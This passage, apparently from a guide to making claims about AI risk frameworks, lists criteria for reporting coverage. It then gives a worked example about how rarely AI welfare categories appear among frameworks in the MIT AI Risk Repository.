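- **Overlap:** whether related frameworks count once or several times, and whether this changes the result.
- **Standard of comparison:** what the share should be, and why.

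For AI welfare, such a claim might read like this. In the December 2025 version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which excludes specialist papers on single risks, 2 of the 72 frameworks with usable risks have at least one category or subcategory on AI welfare. The share is 3% whether related frameworks are counted separately or once. The reviewers created the AI welfare category in 2024. One person coded each entry, and there is no published agreement rate for the category. If every framework that discusses AI pursuing its own goals should also mention AI welfare, 33 of those 35 frameworks fall short.
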